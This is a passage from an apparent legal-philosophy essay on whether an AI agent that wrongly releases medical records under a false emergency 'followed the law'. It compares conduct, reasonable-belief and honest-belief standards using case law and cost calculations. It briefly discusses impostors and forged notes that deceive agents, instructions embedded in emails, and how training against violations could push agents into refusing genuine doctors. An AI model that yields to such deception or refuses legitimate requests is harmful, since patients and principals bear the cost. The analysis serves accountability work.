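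The rule in the example, like many real ones, mentions no mental element. The Model Penal Code fills that gap according to the kind of offence. If releasing the file is an ordinary crime, the prosecution must show at least recklessness, so the agent that overlooked the dates did not commit it. If it is a minor regulatory violation, the Code normally requires no mental element, so the same agent broke the rule when it sent the file.

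## Testing a mistaken justification: must the belief be true, reasonable or only honest?

In variant (b) of the records case, a caller invents an emergency. The agent knows that the patient has not consented, so its mistake does not negate any element of the violation. Its only possible defense is that it was preventing serious harm, but there was no harm to prevent. If only the real circumstances can justify an act, the agent had no justification, but if good grounds for acting are enough, it may have had one.

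Lawyers and philosophers have mostly argued about this using examples of self-defence, where a mistake can kill an innocent person. Their arguments also apply to necessity, the justification the records agent would claim.

### Actual circumstances or reasonable belief

Suppose a stranger runs straight at a man in a dark car park, shouting and holding something that glints. The man hits the stranger, who turns out to be a commuter running for a bus with a phone in his hand. Both sides of the debate would acquit the man if his mistake was reasonable. They disagree about whether he acted permissibly or did something wrong but is not to blame.

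George Fletcher, whose *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978) shaped much of the modern debate, held that only a real attack can justify force, so the man has at most an excuse. Paul Robinson agrees, and calls his own version a "deeds" theory. Robinson and Darley's *Testing Competing Theories of Justification* (1998) explains that this theory justifies an act because it avoids a greater harm, so society would be happy to tolerate the same kind of act in similar circumstances in future. The theory doesn't justify punching a commuter, because the punch avoids no harm.

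Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, also argues that the law's rules of conduct are clearer to the public under a deeds theory. If a court calls the man's punch justified, the public may conclude that people are allowed to hit unarmed commuters. If the court excuses him, the rule is still simply that you may hit someone who is attacking you, and the man escapes punishment for a separate reason that concerns only him.

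Kent Greenawalt, Joshua Dressler and Marcia Baron defend the opposite view, that a reasonable belief can justify, because people have to act on the evidence they have. If the man took as much care as anyone could expect, and did what we would want anyone else with the same evidence to do, it seems odd to tell him that he acted wrongly. Dressler adds that an act can be justified without being good if society finds it tolerable. Hurd (1999), in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*, replies that beliefs affect whether a person is culpable, not whether the act was justified, so someone can do the wrong thing without being to blame for it.

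The deeds theory has more trouble with risk. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that saves most people but kills one in a hundred, and this patient is the one. Most of us would still call the treatment justified. But *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, an article on Robinson's work, contrasts justifying a risk with the "fact-relative" perspective Robinson claims to take, from which a harm either will or will not occur. From that perspective, the doctor gave the patient a fatal drug. Emergencies raise the same difficulty, since a patient who might die without her records might also have recovered without them.

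Some of this disagreement is about the word "justified". Deeds theorists use it to describe what people may do, and their opponents use it to assess a decision. The label matters mainly because it may affect what people other than the defendant are allowed to do.

### The person wrongly attacked

The commuter who sees a fist coming towards him may surely block it, and hit back if he has to. According to the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, the law allows self-defence against an attacker who is excused, such as an insane one, but not against an attacker who is justified. If a reasonable mistake justified the man's punch, the commuter would lose his right to resist, even though all he did was run for a bus. Deeds theorists conclude that the mistake can only excuse the man.

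They make a similar argument about helpers. A security guard who has watched the whole scene, and so knows about the bus, may pull the man away but may not hold the commuter still to be punched. According to *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, Robinson claims that a mistaken justification is only an excuse because he thinks people should assist only those whose acts are justified.

Both arguments assume that a justification is the same for everyone at the scene. Schopp's *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions* discusses part of this assumption as the "incompatibility thesis", which holds that two people fighting each other cannot both be justified. But if justification depends on each person's evidence, both can be justified. The man and the commuter each have good grounds to think they are under attack. The guard has no grounds for helping the man, because he knows the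 truth and cannot rely on someone else's mistake.

This reply still leaves a hard case, in which the commuter realizes how the misunderstanding arose and sees that his attacker is acting reasonably. It would be strange if he lost the right to defend himself by understanding this. To explain why he keeps it, the reasonable-belief theorist must say that he has done nothing to forfeit his protection, which is a fact about him and not about anyone's beliefs. So a reasonable belief does not settle what rights the victim has, even if it settles the verdict on the attacker.

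### Justified without knowing it

The theories also disagree about people who have a justification but don't know it. In *R v Dadson* (1850), an English constable was guarding a copse from which people had been stealing wood. He saw a man named Waters leave with some wood, called on him to stop and shot him in the leg when he ran. The law then allowed an officer to shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only for someone with previous convictions for it. Waters had them, but Dadson did not know that. The judges upheld Dadson's conviction because a fact he didn't know could not justify his shot.

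On Robinson's theory, the shot was justified and Dadson was guilty of an attempt at most, because he did what the law allowed while believing it was a crime. Fletcher would convict him of the full offence, because he required the justifying facts to be real and the person to know them. Dadson also has no justification under a theory based on reasonable belief. *Unwitting Justification* (2019) describes a modern version in which Jones decides to kill a hated rival without noticing that the rival is about to shoot him. Under the Model Penal Code, Jones is guilty of at least attempted murder. Commentators have argued since the 1970s about whether he is also guilty of murder, and the legal philosopher Anthony Duff has called the debate "irresoluble".

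The records agent could be in Dadson's position. Suppose a patient's brother asks for her file, and the agent sends it to clear its backlog, knowing that she has not consented and having no reason to think she is in danger. In fact she is unconscious in another hospital, and the brother passes the file to her doctors just in time. The agent followed the law under the conduct standard but broke it under either belief standard. The conduct standard therefore errs in both directions. It condemns a careful agent deceived by a skilled liar, and it clears an agent that disregarded the law but was lucky, as in the case of the genuine form that an agent believed was forged.

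Robinson and Darley tested which theory matches the views of ordinary people, since both sides had claimed that public opinion supported them. *Testing Competing Theories*, a later chapter on the same research, explains that they predicted from each theory how people would judge various cases, then compared the predictions with people's actual judgments. Those judgments were consistent with the deeds theory and inconsistent with its rival, which gives a defence to anyone who acts for the right reason.

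The result supports Robinson's claim that most people distinguish between doing the right thing and making an understandable mistake. It does not show that they want to punish the mistaken person, because a deeds theorist would acquit him too. It also concerns human defendants, and people may judge a machine differently. Robinson and Darley also discuss changing the forms of acquittal verdict. This would be sensible for AI incidents too, because a bare "not guilty" leaves unclear whether the act was permissible or only forgivable.

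### The rules in force

English criminal law accepts an honest belief. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (Court of Appeal, 1983), Williams saw a man dragging a youth along the street while the youth shouted for help. The man had just seen the youth rob a woman. He falsely told Williams that he was a police officer, but could not produce a warrant card. They fought, and Williams injured the man. The trial judge told the jury that only a reasonable mistake could help Williams, and they convicted him.

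The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Lord Lane held that a jury must judge a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be. If the belief was unreasonable, the jury may doubt that he really held it, but if he did, he can still rely on it. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, approved this rule in *Beckford v The Queen* (1988), a murder case from Jamaica. Parliament then wrote the rule into section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008.

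Lloyd-Jones and Stephens (2023), in *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General*, divide English self-defence into a "trigger", which is what the defendant genuinely believed was happening, and a "response", which is the force he used. The force must be reasonable given that belief. So even in English criminal law, a person who honestly believes that someone is about to slap him may not shoot. A court also disregards beliefs that result from voluntary drinking or drug-taking.

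In *Beckford*, the Privy Council relied on *R v Morgan* (1976), where the House of Lords held that an honest belief in consent was a defence to rape, even if the belief was unreasonable. The Privy Council reasoned that a belief in an attack removes the "intent to act unlawfully", just as a belief in consent removes the intention that rape requires. On this approach, a mistaken justification removes part of the mental element. Parliament abandoned *Morgan* for rape in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which requires a belief in consent to be reasonable, but English law keeps the honest-belief rule for self-defence. Lawmakers can evidently choose either rule without contradicting what they mean by intention.

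Section 34 of Canada's Criminal Code allows people to use force to defend themselves or others only if they believe "on reasonable grounds" that someone is using or threatening force. Most US states also require a reasonable belief, although some, including California, reduce murder to manslaughter if the killer honestly but unreasonably thought he was defending himself.

Section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code allows a person to use force if he believes it is immediately necessary to protect himself from unlawful force, whether or not the belief is reasonable. Under section 3.09, however, a person who was reckless or negligent in forming that belief has no defence to an offence that requires only that level of fault. A man who kills because he carelessly believed he was under attack is therefore not guilty of murder, but he may be guilty of negligent homicide.

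Section 3.02 grades necessity the same way, but it also requires that the harm the person wanted to avoid be greater than the harm the law is meant to prevent. An agent could rely on a belief that a patient was dying, but not on its own opinion that her privacy matters less than the hospital's convenience.

The Code calls all of these acts "justifiable", but this supports Greenawalt's side less than it seems to. According to *§ 17.05 Justification versus Excuse*, part of a criminal law textbook, the Code's drafters doubted that they could draw sensible lines between justifications and excuses, and thought the extra complexity would outweigh the benefits.

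Germany starts from the opposite theory, since section 32 of its Criminal Code justifies force only against a real unlawful attack. But its courts treat someone who wrongly believes in such an attack much like someone who makes a mistake about an offence element, so they do not convict him of an intentional crime. They may convict him of a negligent crime if his mistake was careless and the offence has a negligent version.

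In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a member of the Hells Angels who woke to the sound of people breaking down his front door. Believing that a rival gang had come to kill him, he fired through the door and killed a police officer. The police had come to search the house but had not identified themselves. The court acquitted him even of negligent killing because he could not have avoided the mistake.

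| Law | Reasonable mistake about an attack | Honest but careless mistake |
|---|---|---|
| English criminal law | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| English civil law | Defence available, though the House of Lords left room for a stricter rule | Defence fails |
| Canada and most US states | Acquittal | Defence fails, though some states reduce murder to manslaughter |
| Model Penal Code | Acquittal | Conviction only for an offence of recklessness or negligence |
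| Germany | Acquittal | Conviction only for a negligent offence, if one exists |

The last two rows are almost the same, although the Code calls the mistaken person justified and German law does not. How a system treats careless mistakes evidently depends less on its theory of justification than on whether its drafters chose to grade those mistakes.

### One shooting, two tests

*Ashley*, the civil claim over an earlier police shooting, showed that English law can apply different tests to the same act. A later shooting raised the same issue for police discipline. On 11 December 2015, armed police surrounded a parked car near a court in north London. They had intelligence that the men inside had guns and planned to free a prisoner on his way to be sentenced. An officer known as W80 opened the front passenger door and shot Jermaine Baker dead. W80 said that Baker's hands had moved quickly towards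 a bag on his chest and that he believed Baker was reaching for a gun. The bag contained no gun, but there was an imitation one in the back of the car.

Prosecutors decided that there was not enough evidence to charge any officer. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police, nevertheless directed W80's force to bring disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC accepted that his belief was honest but alleged that it was unreasonable. W80 went to court, arguing that the honest-belief test should apply to discipline as well as crime. The High Court agreed. The Court of Appeal rejected both that test and the civil test, under which a mistaken belief counts only if it was reasonable. It held that a panel should apply the regulation's own words, which require force to be "necessary, proportionate and reasonable in all the circumstances". In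 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously chose the civil test.

The judges in *Ashley* had a principled basis for applying different tests in criminal and tort law. Lloyd-Jones and Stephens quote Lord Scott's explanation that criminal law punishes people and should not generally punish them for honest mistakes, whereas tort law has to balance one person's rights against another's. He thought it wholly unacceptable to set aside a victim's right not to suffer violence because someone else had made an unreasonable mistake.

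The history of the disciplinary rules also mattered. Until 2008 they forbade officers to "knowingly" use more force than was reasonable, and the version adopted that year omitted that word. A government review had recommended moving police discipline away from punishment and towards learning.

The government has since reversed the result. *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* (2025) advised it to return to the criminal test, mainly because of the ruling's effect on morale, recruitment and retention. Godwin and Fulford cite police chiefs' evidence that the number of armed officers had fallen by 583, or 8.8%, since April 2019. This is weak evidence of the ruling's effect, because the decline started before any court had ruled against W80. Godwin and Fulford describe the court decisions as only one of several factors, though probably a significant one.

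The new rule took effect on 30 June 2026. According to the law firm Weightmans' *Police misconduct and use of force*, officers may now use force only "when they honestly believe this to be necessary", and the force itself must still be necessary, proportionate and reasonable. A panel can still disbelieve an officer whose story is implausible. In the House of Lords, a speaker quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) had complained that the change would let officers rely on unreasonable mistakes and that the government was making it without public consultation.

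The IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) sets out the old test as whether the force was acceptable in the circumstances as the officer "honestly and reasonably believed them to be". The new test omits only the words "and reasonably". The old test still governs allegations that came to light before 30 June, but the IOPC has decided that officers who fail the old test but pass the new one should not normally face a hearing. Otherwise, an officer could lose his job for something that would not be misconduct if done on the day of the hearing.

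### Choosing a standard for AI agents

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, has no separate section on justification defences, so it leaves the choice of standard open. The philosophical dispute over whether a reasonable mistake justifies an act or only excuses it may matter more for machines than for people. Both sides of that dispute would acquit a person who made a reasonable mistake. But excuses exist to spare people undeserved blame, and perhaps blaming an AI agent cannot be unfair to it. If a reasonable mistake only excuses, drafters could leave the defence out of a standard for machines without wronging anyone. If it justifies, the mistaken agent decided as we would want any agent with the same evidence to decide, and it is hard to see why we should call that decision lawless.

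Drafters can make progress without settling this dispute, because they need the verdict for practical purposes. It should show whether an agent can be trusted to obey the law and give developers a sensible target for training the next one.

The conduct standard can guide an agent that does not yet know the facts. For example, a rule that permits release only in a real emergency shows the records agent what to find out. The most obvious argument against the standard, that no agent can act on facts it cannot know, is therefore too strong. Helen Frowe made a similar argument about self-defence, claiming that accounts of permissibility based on the actual facts cannot guide action, and Steinhoff rejects it in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*. The standard is harder to defend when the agent has checked everything it reasonably can and is still wrong. It has then committed a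 violation that even an excellent agent could have avoided only by refusing to help.

Using the conduct standard would distort training. Suppose the agent receives a hundred calls that all resemble the careful version of variant (b), with a matching phone number and accurate details about the patient. Ninety-seven come from real emergency doctors and three from impostors. Under the conduct standard, an agent that releases all hundred files commits three violations, while an agent that refuses every caller commits none, because the rule allows release in an emergency but does not require it. Training against violations would therefore produce an agent that withholds files from ninety-seven doctors treating emergency patients. Under the reasonable-belief standard, neither agent commits a violation, so avoiding violations gives the developer no reason to train the agent to refuse.

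Lawmakers could correct this by requiring release in a real emergency, so that the agent that always refuses would commit ninety-seven violations. But justifications such as self-defence and necessity usually permit an act without requiring it, so lawmakers would have to write a matching duty for each one. In some settings they may also want agents to favour refusal. If an agent can order an arrest or cut off a prisoner's medicine, a wrongful act may be so much worse than a wrongful refusal that a conduct standard is justified despite its drawbacks.

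The conduct standard still requires no inquiry into beliefs, and it takes the patient's loss into account. But a finding that the agent followed the law does not have to settle whether the hospital owes her compensation, just as the officer's acquittal did not settle the civil claim in *Ashley*.

A more serious objection to counting reasonable mistakes as compliance is that principals could exploit the standard. A law-following AI agent would refuse a prison official's order to stop a prisoner's medicine illegally. But an official who wants to harm the prisoner could instead give the agent a convincing forged note saying that the medicine has become dangerous. If the agent then stops the medicine, it has followed the law under the reasonable-belief standard. The official has still broken the law, because criminal law generally treats someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime as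 having committed it himself. But O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following agents in government partly because officials are hard to hold to account, and a deceived agent provides no check on them.

Moving to a conduct standard would not protect this prisoner, because an agent that believes the note is true will stop the medicine under any standard. But a standard can give developers a reason to build agents that check such notes. The conduct standard gives them a strong reason, and the reasonable-belief standard also gives them one, as long as the test of reasonableness takes account of who supplied the information and what they stood to gain. The English exception for drunken mistakes suggests, as a further safeguard, that a hospital which switches off caller checks to save time should not be able to benefit from the resulting mistakes.

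Principals can also deceive agents on a larger scale than they can deceive people. A story that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool every copy, so a mistake that was reasonable the first time may happen thousands of times before anyone notices. Investigators should therefore not leave an agent unchanged just because they find its mistake was reasonable.

The case for the honest-belief standard is weaker. Lord Scott's reason for it was that people should not be punished for honest mistakes, but the records agent does not face imprisonment. Godwin and Fulford worried that officers would leave armed units, a concern that does not apply to software. The government also defended its reform by pointing to split-second decisions, but an agent can often make several checks in a second. The review of an AI incident is closer to police discipline as the 2008 rules conceived it, where the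 aim was to learn and improve, and reviewers with that aim need to find unreasonable beliefs.

The honest-belief standard would also reward gullibility, since it clears the agent even in the careless version of variant (b). A developer that made the agent more sceptical would not improve its record. Whether the belief was honest still matters for diagnosis, because an agent that foolishly believed there was an emergency needs a different fix from an agent that never cared whether there was one. The Model Penal Code's graded scheme can reflect this difference by treating the foolish agent as negligent rather than as a deliberate lawbreaker.

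Overall, the reasonable-belief standard is the best default for an agent that claims a justification. Under it, "followed the law" should mean only that the agent made an acceptable decision on its evidence, not that others must let it continue. If a hospital security system detects that the caller has faked his number, it should block the transfer, however reasonable the records agent's belief is. A second agent that knows the number is fake cannot help send the file and then rely on the first agent's innocence, just as the guard in the car park could not rely on the man's mistake.

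### The false emergency

In the careful version of variant (b), the investigator first asks what prompted the agent to act. The logs show that the agent checked the caller's number, the patient's date of birth and her treatment before it sent anything. If it refuses in reruns whenever the caller mentions no danger, the best explanation is that it believed there was an emergency.

The investigator then looks at what the agent sent. On the facts the agent believed, the caller needed to know which drugs the patient was taking, so releasing a list of them was necessary. If the agent sent the whole file, including ten years of psychiatric notes, most of the release was unnecessary even in the emergency it believed was happening. That part of the release broke the rule under all three standards, however convincing the caller was.

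If the agent sent only the list, the outcome depends on which standard applies, and the wording of the rule may already settle that. The hospital's rule allows release without consent only if it "is necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm". Read literally, this requires that the release actually be necessary, so the agent broke the rule. If the rule instead allowed release whenever the agent "reasonably believes" it is necessary, the agent would have complied, and its justification would not be mistaken, because the exception would require only the reasonable belief.

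Under US health-privacy rules, for example, a hospital may disclose a patient's information if it believes "in good faith" that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety, and that the recipient is reasonably able to do so (45 CFR 164.512(j)). The rule presumes good faith if the hospital relied on a credible statement from someone with apparent knowledge or authority. Under a companion provision, acting on such a belief also satisfies the hospital's usual duty to verify who is asking.

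The careful version fits this clause well. A caller with a hospital's number and accurate details about the patient's treatment appears to have both knowledge and authority, so the rule would presume that the disclosure was in good faith. The disclosure would be lawful even though there was no emergency and no doctor.

In the careless version, the hospital would probably lose the presumption, because an unsupported email is not very credible. But losing the presumption does not prove bad faith. If "good faith" means only honesty, the disclosure would still be lawful if the hospital could show that it sincerely believed the story. If a regulator or court also expects some minimum of care, the hospital would have broken the rule. A drafter who wants to require care should therefore write "reasonably believes" rather than rely on "good faith".

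The clause also refers to the hospital's belief, not the belief of whoever handled the request. A nurse might have marked the caller as a known impostor an hour earlier, in a system that the records agent could not read. The agent's belief would be just as reasonable, but the hospital would find it much harder to claim that it had acted in good faith.

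## Deciding what it was reasonable for an AI agent to believe

The reasonable-belief standard only works if investigators can tell a reasonable mistake from an unreasonable one. When a person makes the mistake, courts ask what a reasonable person would have believed in the same position. The right comparison for an AI agent is less obvious. A hospital's records agent can read a patient's entire file in seconds, but it cannot meet a visitor in person. Unless someone has given it a log of past calls, it also won't know if a caller rang yesterday under another name.

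### Whom to compare the agent with

The most familiar standard is what an ordinary person would have believed. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people generally should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. By that standard, if an ordinary clerk would have noticed that two dates of birth differ, the agent should have noticed too.

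Comparing the agent with a human in the same job seems right as a minimum, but the standard is too low for an agent that can do things no clerk can. A clerk with five minutes to spare will not read four hundred pages of notes to find out whether the patient once warned staff about a violent ex-husband, but the agent can read them while the caller is still explaining himself. In other situations the agent cannot meet the standard, for example when a receptionist would have become suspicious because a visitor looked nervous.

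"Ordinary" is also ambiguous, because it can mean what people usually do or what they ought to do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This point matters more for AI agents than for tugs. If a few companies supply most of the agents that hospitals use, and none of those agents rings callers back, a test based on usual practice lets the companies set their own standard.

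A second possible standard is what a human expert would believe. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, who suggests that the law might expect more of algorithms than of people, just as it expects more of professionals than of laypeople. An experienced records officer knows that some callers invent emergencies and that the number on the screen is weak evidence of who is calling. A hospital that gives an agent this officer's job can fairly expect it to know the same things. But experts also have habits that suit human limits. The officer may check only every tenth form against the file because checking them all would take all day, but that reason would not justify an agent in doing the same.

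To decide whether an agent should have expected harm, O'Keefe and colleagues propose asking what a reasonable person with the agent's information and cognitive capabilities would have expected. This test adapts easily to other beliefs. It takes account of the agent's speed, since a person who could read four hundred pages in a second would be careless not to read them. It can also allow for what the agent cannot perceive, but that allowance should be limited. Courts hold a blind pedestrian to the standard of a reasonable blind person, but they still expect him to use a stick or find some other way of avoiding obstacles. Similarly, an agent that cannot see a caller should use checks that do not depend on sight.

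The formula fails if "capabilities" includes poor judgement. Suppose a model is unusually gullible. A reasonable person who was equally gullible would also have believed the caller, so the agent passes, and the test becomes the honest-belief standard. English judges rejected a similar argument in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. When it did, his lawyers said he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. The court held him to the caution of a prudent man, because a rule that varied with each person's judgement could not serve as a standard.

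Ordinary people seem to adjust the comparison in a related way. In the experiments reported in *How to make a reasonable person*, participants imagined a reasonable person by starting with the defendant and keeping the defendant's normal attributes. They would presumably keep a telephone agent's inability to see faces, since that is normal for such an agent. It is harder to guess whether they would also keep a weakness that all current models share. They should not, because an error would then become reasonable by being widespread. The best version of the formula therefore combines the agent's information, speed and senses with the judgement of someone competent to do the job.

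Mihailis Diamantis would replace the imagined reasonable person with a comparison of injury rates. Under his proposal, quoted in the workshop proceedings, an AI behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of work. He thinks comparing algorithms with reasonable people may set too low a standard, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks.

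To see how his test works, suppose human clerks wrongly release 6 files in every 10,000 requests, AI agents wrongly release 2, and agents handle three-quarters of the requests. The combined error rate is then 3 in 10,000. An agent that makes 4 errors in 10,000 fails the test, although it is safer than the average clerk. If agents later take over all the work, the combined rate falls to 2, and every agent with a worse-than-average record counts as unreasonable, however good agents have become.

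A rising standard may be welcome, and the test needs no evidence about what the agent believed. But it cannot settle a single incident. A hospital that handles 2,000 requests a year at the combined rate would expect fewer than one wrongful release, so one mistake is very weak evidence of the agent's true rate. An agent with an excellent record can also make a foolish mistake. The injury rate is useful for deciding whether to keep using a model, provided that it counts wrongful refusals as well as wrongful releases. Otherwise the test rewards refusing everyone, as the conduct standard does.

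### Whether models judge reasonableness as people do

If AI models already share people's sense of what is reasonable, it should be easier to hold agents to a human standard. The workshop discussed evidence on this from an experiment on people and a later repetition with models.

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, asked people to judge four accidents in which somebody hadn't taken a precaution. He varied how common the precaution was (90% or 10% of people took it) and whether it was cheap or expensive. Participants said whether the person was negligent and how confident they were, which together gave a negligence score on a 21-point scale. The score was 4.98 points higher when the precaution was common. It was about 1.1 points higher when the precaution was cheap enough to be worth its cost, a difference that could be due to chance. Legal textbooks teach roughly the reverse,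 that common practice is only evidence of what care requires and that the cost of a precaution matters a great deal.

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) gave the same accidents to seven language models and collected about 5,500 judgements. In half of them, the model played one of 99 invented people, each with a short biography. The models judged each accident in a fresh session, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another. When the models played these people, common practice moved their scores by 9.71 points and cost by 4.41. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked common practice above cost, as people do. But both effects were larger than in people, about twice as large for common practice and four times as large for cost.

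Arbel considers two explanations for the difference over cost. Models may have learned the textbook view from legal writing, or people may care about cost, but too little for a study the size of Jaeger's to detect. A larger study of people could distinguish between the two explanations.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest in the workshop proceedings that such comparisons might eventually justify trusting some AI systems to judge reasonableness as well as people do. Arbel's models offer encouraging evidence of a narrower ability, predicting how people would judge someone else's carelessness. That doesn't show that an agent would act carefully itself, since many people who can spot a careless driver also drive carelessly. The models' sensitivity to common practice can be a drawback as well as a strength, because an agent that decides whether to ring a caller back based on what everyone else does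 would repeat the tug owners' mistake.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, gives more reason for caution. They asked 26 models for the reasonable quantity of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They compared the answers with a survey of 500 people, about half of whom had answered the same questions, while the rest gave the ideal quantity. The models' typical answers were often close to the human ones, but some favoured governments and companies. The median human answer for a reasonable wait before a criminal trial was 6 weeks, and the median model answer was 12. For the share of profits that a car maker should spend on extra safety features, the figures were 15% and 5%.

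Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' typical answers were never wildly different from people's. That is hard to accept for how long a government may detain an immigrant before removal, since the median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for models. It is especially unwelcome for agents that exercise government powers to lean towards the government. An agency should not let a model decide alone whether another copy of that model behaved reasonably.

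### The duty to check

An agent can also go wrong by acting too soon on a belief that its evidence reasonably supported. Whether the mistake is unreasonable depends on how much time, effort or money a check would have taken and what it would have prevented.

In variant (b) of the records case, a caller says he is a doctor treating an unconscious patient. Suppose that withholding the records in a real emergency does 20 units of harm and releasing them in a false one does 5. If *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, the expected harm is 20*p* from withholding and 5(1 − *p*) from releasing. Releasing is better when 5(1 − *p*) is less than 20*p*, which is when *p* is above 0.2. If those are its only two options, the agent can have serious doubts about the caller and still be right to help him.

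Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 such calls, of which 30% are genuine. An agent that always releases the records gives them to 700 impostors, for a total harm of 3,500. An agent that always withholds them fails 300 real doctors, for a total harm of 6,000. Releasing is therefore the better policy, which is consistent with 30% being above the threshold of 0.2.

But the agent has a third option: it can call back on the published number of the hospital where the caller claims to work. Assume that calling back catches 90% of false claims, rejects no genuine caller and does 1 unit of harm per genuine call because of the delay. The 70 impostors who still get through cause 350 units of harm and the delays cause 300, for a total of 650. Releasing the records immediately was better than refusing, but it did more than five times as much harm as calling back would have done. The agent's mistakes about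 the impostors were unreasonable because it skipped a check that does little harm and catches most false claims.

The call-back also gives the agent better grounds for believing the caller. Before the check, a caller has a 30% chance of being genuine, so releasing is more of a gamble than an act based on belief. Of the 370 callers who pass, 300 are genuine, or 81%. A rule that permits release only when the agent "reasonably believes" there is an emergency may well not cover release before the check, even if releasing does less harm on average than refusing. It should cover release after the check.

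Lawyers call this reasoning the Hand formula, after Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tug decision. Under the formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Here the call-backs cost 300 and prevent 3,150 of harm.

The result depends heavily on the share of callers who are genuine. In the last section's example, 97 of every 100 calls with a matching phone number and accurate details came from real emergency doctors. The table applies the same costs to both situations.

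| Policy for 1,000 calls | Total cost if 30% are genuine | Total cost if 97% are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 3,500 | 150 |
| Always withhold | 6,000 | 19,400 |
| Ring back first | 650 | 985 |

When nearly every caller is genuine, calling back does more harm than it prevents, because it delays 970 doctors to stop 27 impostors. On these figures, calling back is the best policy when between about 3% and 82% of calls are genuine. In the careful version of variant (b), the caller had disguised his number, and calling back would probably have exposed him. The agent still acted reasonably in not calling back if 97% of such callers are honest, but unreasonably if 30% are.

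Whether a belief is reasonable also depends on how quickly the agent can check it. A nurse who has to find the number, wait for the switchboard and leave her other patients may cause a real delay, while an agent could query a hospital directory in a second. If 97% of calls are genuine, a check that catches nine impostors in ten is worthwhile only if it does less than about 0.14 units of harm per genuine call. An instant directory check might meet that condition when a phone call would not. A belief that is reasonable for a busy nurse can therefore be unreasonable for an agent that had a faster way to test it.

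Nobody will know these quantities exactly, and putting privacy and medical harm on one scale is contestable. Investigators can still ask which checks were available, roughly how burdensome each would have been and how often it would have caught a false claim. They should not assume that a jury would reason this way unprompted, because the burden of a precaution mattered little to Jaeger's participants. A drafter who wants agents to make easy checks should write that duty into the rule.

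### When every copy makes the same mistake

A story that fools one human clerk may not fool another. Suppose an impostor's story would deceive one clerk in ten. If he tries it at a hundred hospitals, he gets about ten files. If all hundred hospitals use the same AI agent, he may get nearly all the files or nearly none. The average could be the same if impostors picked stories at random and one in ten fooled the agent, but they can keep trying stories until one works, then use it at every hospital that uses the agent.

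Buying agents from different companies may help less than one would hope. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the spread of models' answers differed significantly from that of people's on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually more uniform. For example, most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give. The study also cites earlier work in which different models gave strikingly similar replies to open-ended questions. These findings concern opinions and free writing, so they do not prove that different models will believe the same lies, but they are a reason to give a second model's agreement less weight than a second person's.

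As impostors learn what works, a reasonable policy can become unreasonable even if what the agent hears stays the same. Suppose the story spreads, and the 300 genuine calls now come with 3,000 false ones. Only 9% of callers are genuine, well below the 20% threshold. Releasing without a check now leads to a loss of 15,000, compared with 6,000 for refusing everyone. It became the worse of the two policies when the number of false calls passed 1,200.

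Checks also become less effective over time. If impostors find a way to answer the call-backs themselves, the check might catch only 10% of false claims. Ringing back on the original 1,000 calls would then cost 3,450 in total, barely less than the 3,500 it costs to release the records without checking.

A clerk who hears the same dramatic story three times in a week will start to doubt it. An agent that begins each call with no memory of the others can't notice the repetition, so if it is judged only on its own information, the copy that takes the thousandth call is as blameless as the copy that took the first. The hospital could spot the pattern, because it has the logs and may already have had complaints from patients.

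When judging whether an agent's belief was reasonable, investigators should count warnings the hospital had received as information the agent ought to have had, because passing a warning to every copy may take only an extra line in the agent's instructions. The earlier objection to treating an agent as *knowing* everything it could have worked out does not apply here, because it concerned violations that require knowledge. A test of reasonableness is supposed to cover what the agent should have known.

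### What developers say about unverified claims

Anthropic has published guidance on this problem in its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. The January 2026 version accepts that Claude usually cannot verify who is talking to it. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are safe enough to grant even if most senders have bad intentions. The calculation about 1,000 callers is a numerical version of this method. The constitution also warns that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

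OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, took a similar approach in its 2025 versions. The model can consider what users say about who they are and what they want, even though it cannot confirm it. It should give these claims less weight as the risk of the request rises, because even a small share of false claims could then lead to serious harm. By default, the Model Spec also gives no authority to instructions that the model finds in web pages, files and other software's output. If an email says "the patient has agreed, send the file", the agent may treat it as evidence about consent but not as an order.

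Neither document is law, and neither specifies how probable an emergency must be before an agent releases a file. They are still relevant to an investigation, because a developer can hardly argue that a belief was reasonable if it had instructed the model in its own guidance not to form beliefs that way. If the agent followed the guidance, that is weaker evidence in the developer's favour, because the guidance may set too low a standard.

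### The security tests of 2026

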